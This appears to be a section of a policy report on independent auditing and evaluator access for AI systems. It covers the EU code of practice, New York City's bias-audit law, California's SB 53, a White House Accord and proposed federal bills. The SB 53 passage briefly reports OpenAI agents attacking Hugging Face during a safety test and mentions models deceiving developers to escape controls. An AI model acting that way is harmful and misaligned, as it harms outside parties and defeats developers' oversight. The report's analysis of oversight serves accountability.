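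The Act's code of practice for general-purpose models goes further on external evaluation. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Its chapter on safety and security includes two commitments to outside evaluators.

Before releasing a model, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test it for systemic risks. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been assessed, or if they have searched properly for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

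After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable public models. This includes the models' chains of thought, where available, and versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and generally may not delay the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

This commitment is more valuable to an independent researcher than anything in the AI Act itself. It covers depth of access, cost, publication and retaliation. But the company still sets the admission criteria and picks the evaluators, so it could comply while choosing only people it expects to be friendly. The commitment also covers only models on the market, not those a company uses internally.

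### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 illustrates how a weak audit mandate works in practice. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have those tools independently audited for bias every year, publish the results and notify applicants. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and can be higher for later ones.

Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

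*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, or under 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's own judgement, and employers have wide discretion to decide whether theirs do. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law, has decided that it is exempt, or does not use such a tool at all.

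This ambiguity may be worse than a low compliance rate, because an enforcement agency can pursue companies it knows are breaking the law. A better law would require every large employer to file a short statement saying whether it uses a covered tool. A false statement would then be a violation that an investigator could prove.

*Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime. Industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so much that most companies thought theirs were exempt. The law also left it unclear who counted as an independent auditor. Even auditors hired by a company struggled to get data from employers and from the firms that made the tools. A law that requires audits should therefore also require both the audited company and the company that built the system to give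 auditors the evidence they need.

The audits that employers did publish can also mislead. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The audits report how sex and racial groups fared when employers used the tools. The city's rules let an audit combine data from several employers, which can hide a problem at one of them. For example, one employer might select 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.5. If a larger employer selects 360 of 900 men and 360 of 900 women, the combined ratio is 0.95.

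The city's enforcement relied mainly on complaints, although applicants rarely know which tool rejected them. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes a state audit covering the law's first two years, when the city received only two complaints. The city reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The city has agreed to adopt most of the state's recommendations.

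Hiring tools are much simpler than frontier models, and many of the employers had little technical expertise, so the same failures may not occur with AI developers. But an AI law could easily share the features that weakened the hiring law, especially letting companies decide whether it applies to them and leaving enforcement to complaints from people who cannot see the system.

### California's SB 53

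The United States has no federal law that requires frontier AI developers to admit outside evaluators. The most relevant state law is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 (Office of Governor Newsom, 2025). It took effect in January 2026.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and to report on new models when they release them. They must also regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

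The law doesn't require an outside audit or give researchers access to models. It helps researchers mainly by putting companies' promises on record and prohibiting some false statements about those promises. An auditor who finds evidence that a company is ignoring its framework can give that evidence to the Attorney General but cannot enforce the law personally.

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to California's emergency office. According to the California Legislature's summary, the bill exempts these reports from the state's public records law, so a journalist can't obtain them by filing a request. From 2027, the office will publish an annual summary of the reports without naming companies.

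Many serious failures do not count as incidents. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The duty is slightly broader than that, because a model that deceives its developer to escape controls can count even if nobody gets hurt. The exclusion for tests designed to provoke such behaviour still leaves a large gap, since developers are most likely to discover it during tests.

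Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists changes that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some types of incident to cases of actual harm, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The last change matters for embedded evaluators, who may see as much as employees do without having the same protection if they speak out.

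Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that state lawmakers find it "unclear" whether AI companies are following the law. It also reports that, since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's leaders have called for SB 53 to be strengthened. Requiring an outside compliance audit would help lawmakers determine whether companies are complying.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its commitments, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as voluntary, include internal controls, independent audits and a board committee to review progress. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

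The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the hiring deadline and still have no audit findings a year later.

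The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that agreed the dates, has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). It has also told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The administration can put political pressure on a company that refuses, but it could stop if its priorities change.

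The Accord gives journalists and independent researchers no access. The government may also keep its own reviews private. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials would not comment on whether they would publish the framework for their voluntary model reviews.

### Three federal bills and Amodei's plan

Three proposals in Congress would replace these voluntary arrangements with legal duties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

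| Proposal | Status on 4 December 2026 | Who would test models | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill from Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill from Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

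Rep. Jay Obernolte, Trahan and four others introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, so the July terms may change.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have required large developers to hire a third party each year to check whether they had followed their own safety framework. The largest would also have had to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their precautions were good enough. That judgement is harder than the yearly check because it requires deciding how much risk is acceptable, whereas an auditor can check compliance by comparing the written framework with what the company did.

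Both kinds of examiner would get access to relevant records, staff and systems, including unredacted documents, but a developer could forbid the compliance auditor from taking notes or copying material. Some control over copying is reasonable to protect trade secrets. However, a complete ban on notes would make it hard for an auditor to defend a disputed finding months later. A better rule would allow secure notes that stay on the developer's premises.

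Under the bill, the developer would publish a summary of the compliance audit and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, explaining the redactions. The bill was inconsistent about what the government would see. One clause would send it the redacted audit report, while another would send it an unredacted copy of any publication with redactions. Congress should require the unredacted report, because otherwise nobody outside the company could check whether the redactions were justified.

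The verification organisation would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not negotiate softer wording before the government saw the findings. It would also have to describe any important limits on its access. It could lose its licence if models it had verified proved too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems, although the developer would still choose and pay them.

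The July bill also defined incidents more broadly than SB 53. It would count any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody was injured, and require a report within 72 hours. Members of the public could also submit confidential reports. Outside researchers would benefit from these reporting channels and the published audits, but would get no right to examine a model.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government employees would test models before internal use as well as before public release, which would solve the problem of companies hiring their own examiners. Independent researchers would benefit only from what the government published. But people harmed by a model's unintended actions could sue the developer under the bill's liability rules and then demand internal documents as evidence.

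Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the act's biggest problem. The July FRONTIER Act had a similar weakness. It would have given the regulator 180 days to write licensing rules, and developers a year after the first suitable licence was issued to hire a verifier.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, outlines a legislative plan by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The plan would require Anthropic and its competitors to provide some of what Anthropic now offers voluntarily. It would mainly benefit government and embedded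 evaluators, so journalists would again depend on what those evaluators could publish.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, according to Hashim and colleagues, but Trump could still veto a bill.

### Objections to compulsory access

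One objection is that the industry will capture the system, and that the rules will protect the companies they are meant to control. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". A large developer can afford lawyers and evaluators more easily than a new competitor, so it may favour rules that look strict. The July FRONTIER Act limited this problem by requiring licensed verifiers only for companies that have over $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years.

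Capture could also happen through the body that sets the standards. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the head of the Super Intelligence Force may let industry leaders establish a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. Such a body would have expertise, but if developers appointed its members, it could license only auditors they liked. Most members of an oversight board like Raji's would need to come from outside the industry, and a separate way for researchers to get access would still be valuable in case the board failed.

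Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest companies. Even if verification cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.6% of a $10 billion three-year budget. The shortage of good methods and qualified people is harder to fix. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, such as third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. Lawmakers could start with questions that auditors can already answer, such as whether a company followed its own framework, and add harder ones as methods improve.

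Security is a stronger objection, but as with voluntary access, it applies mainly to the weights and internal systems. It is a poor reason to withhold totals, incident reports or old audit findings from everyone else. Article 40's approach is sensible because a platform that raises a security concern must also propose a safer way to provide the data.

Compulsory audits may also become a box-ticking exercise. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code and conduct* (2024) warns that companies have long used audits to get around stricter oversight, and notes that there is no consensus on what makes an auditor independent. New York's experience suggests that both concerns are justified. Spot checks by the regulator would make box-ticking harder.
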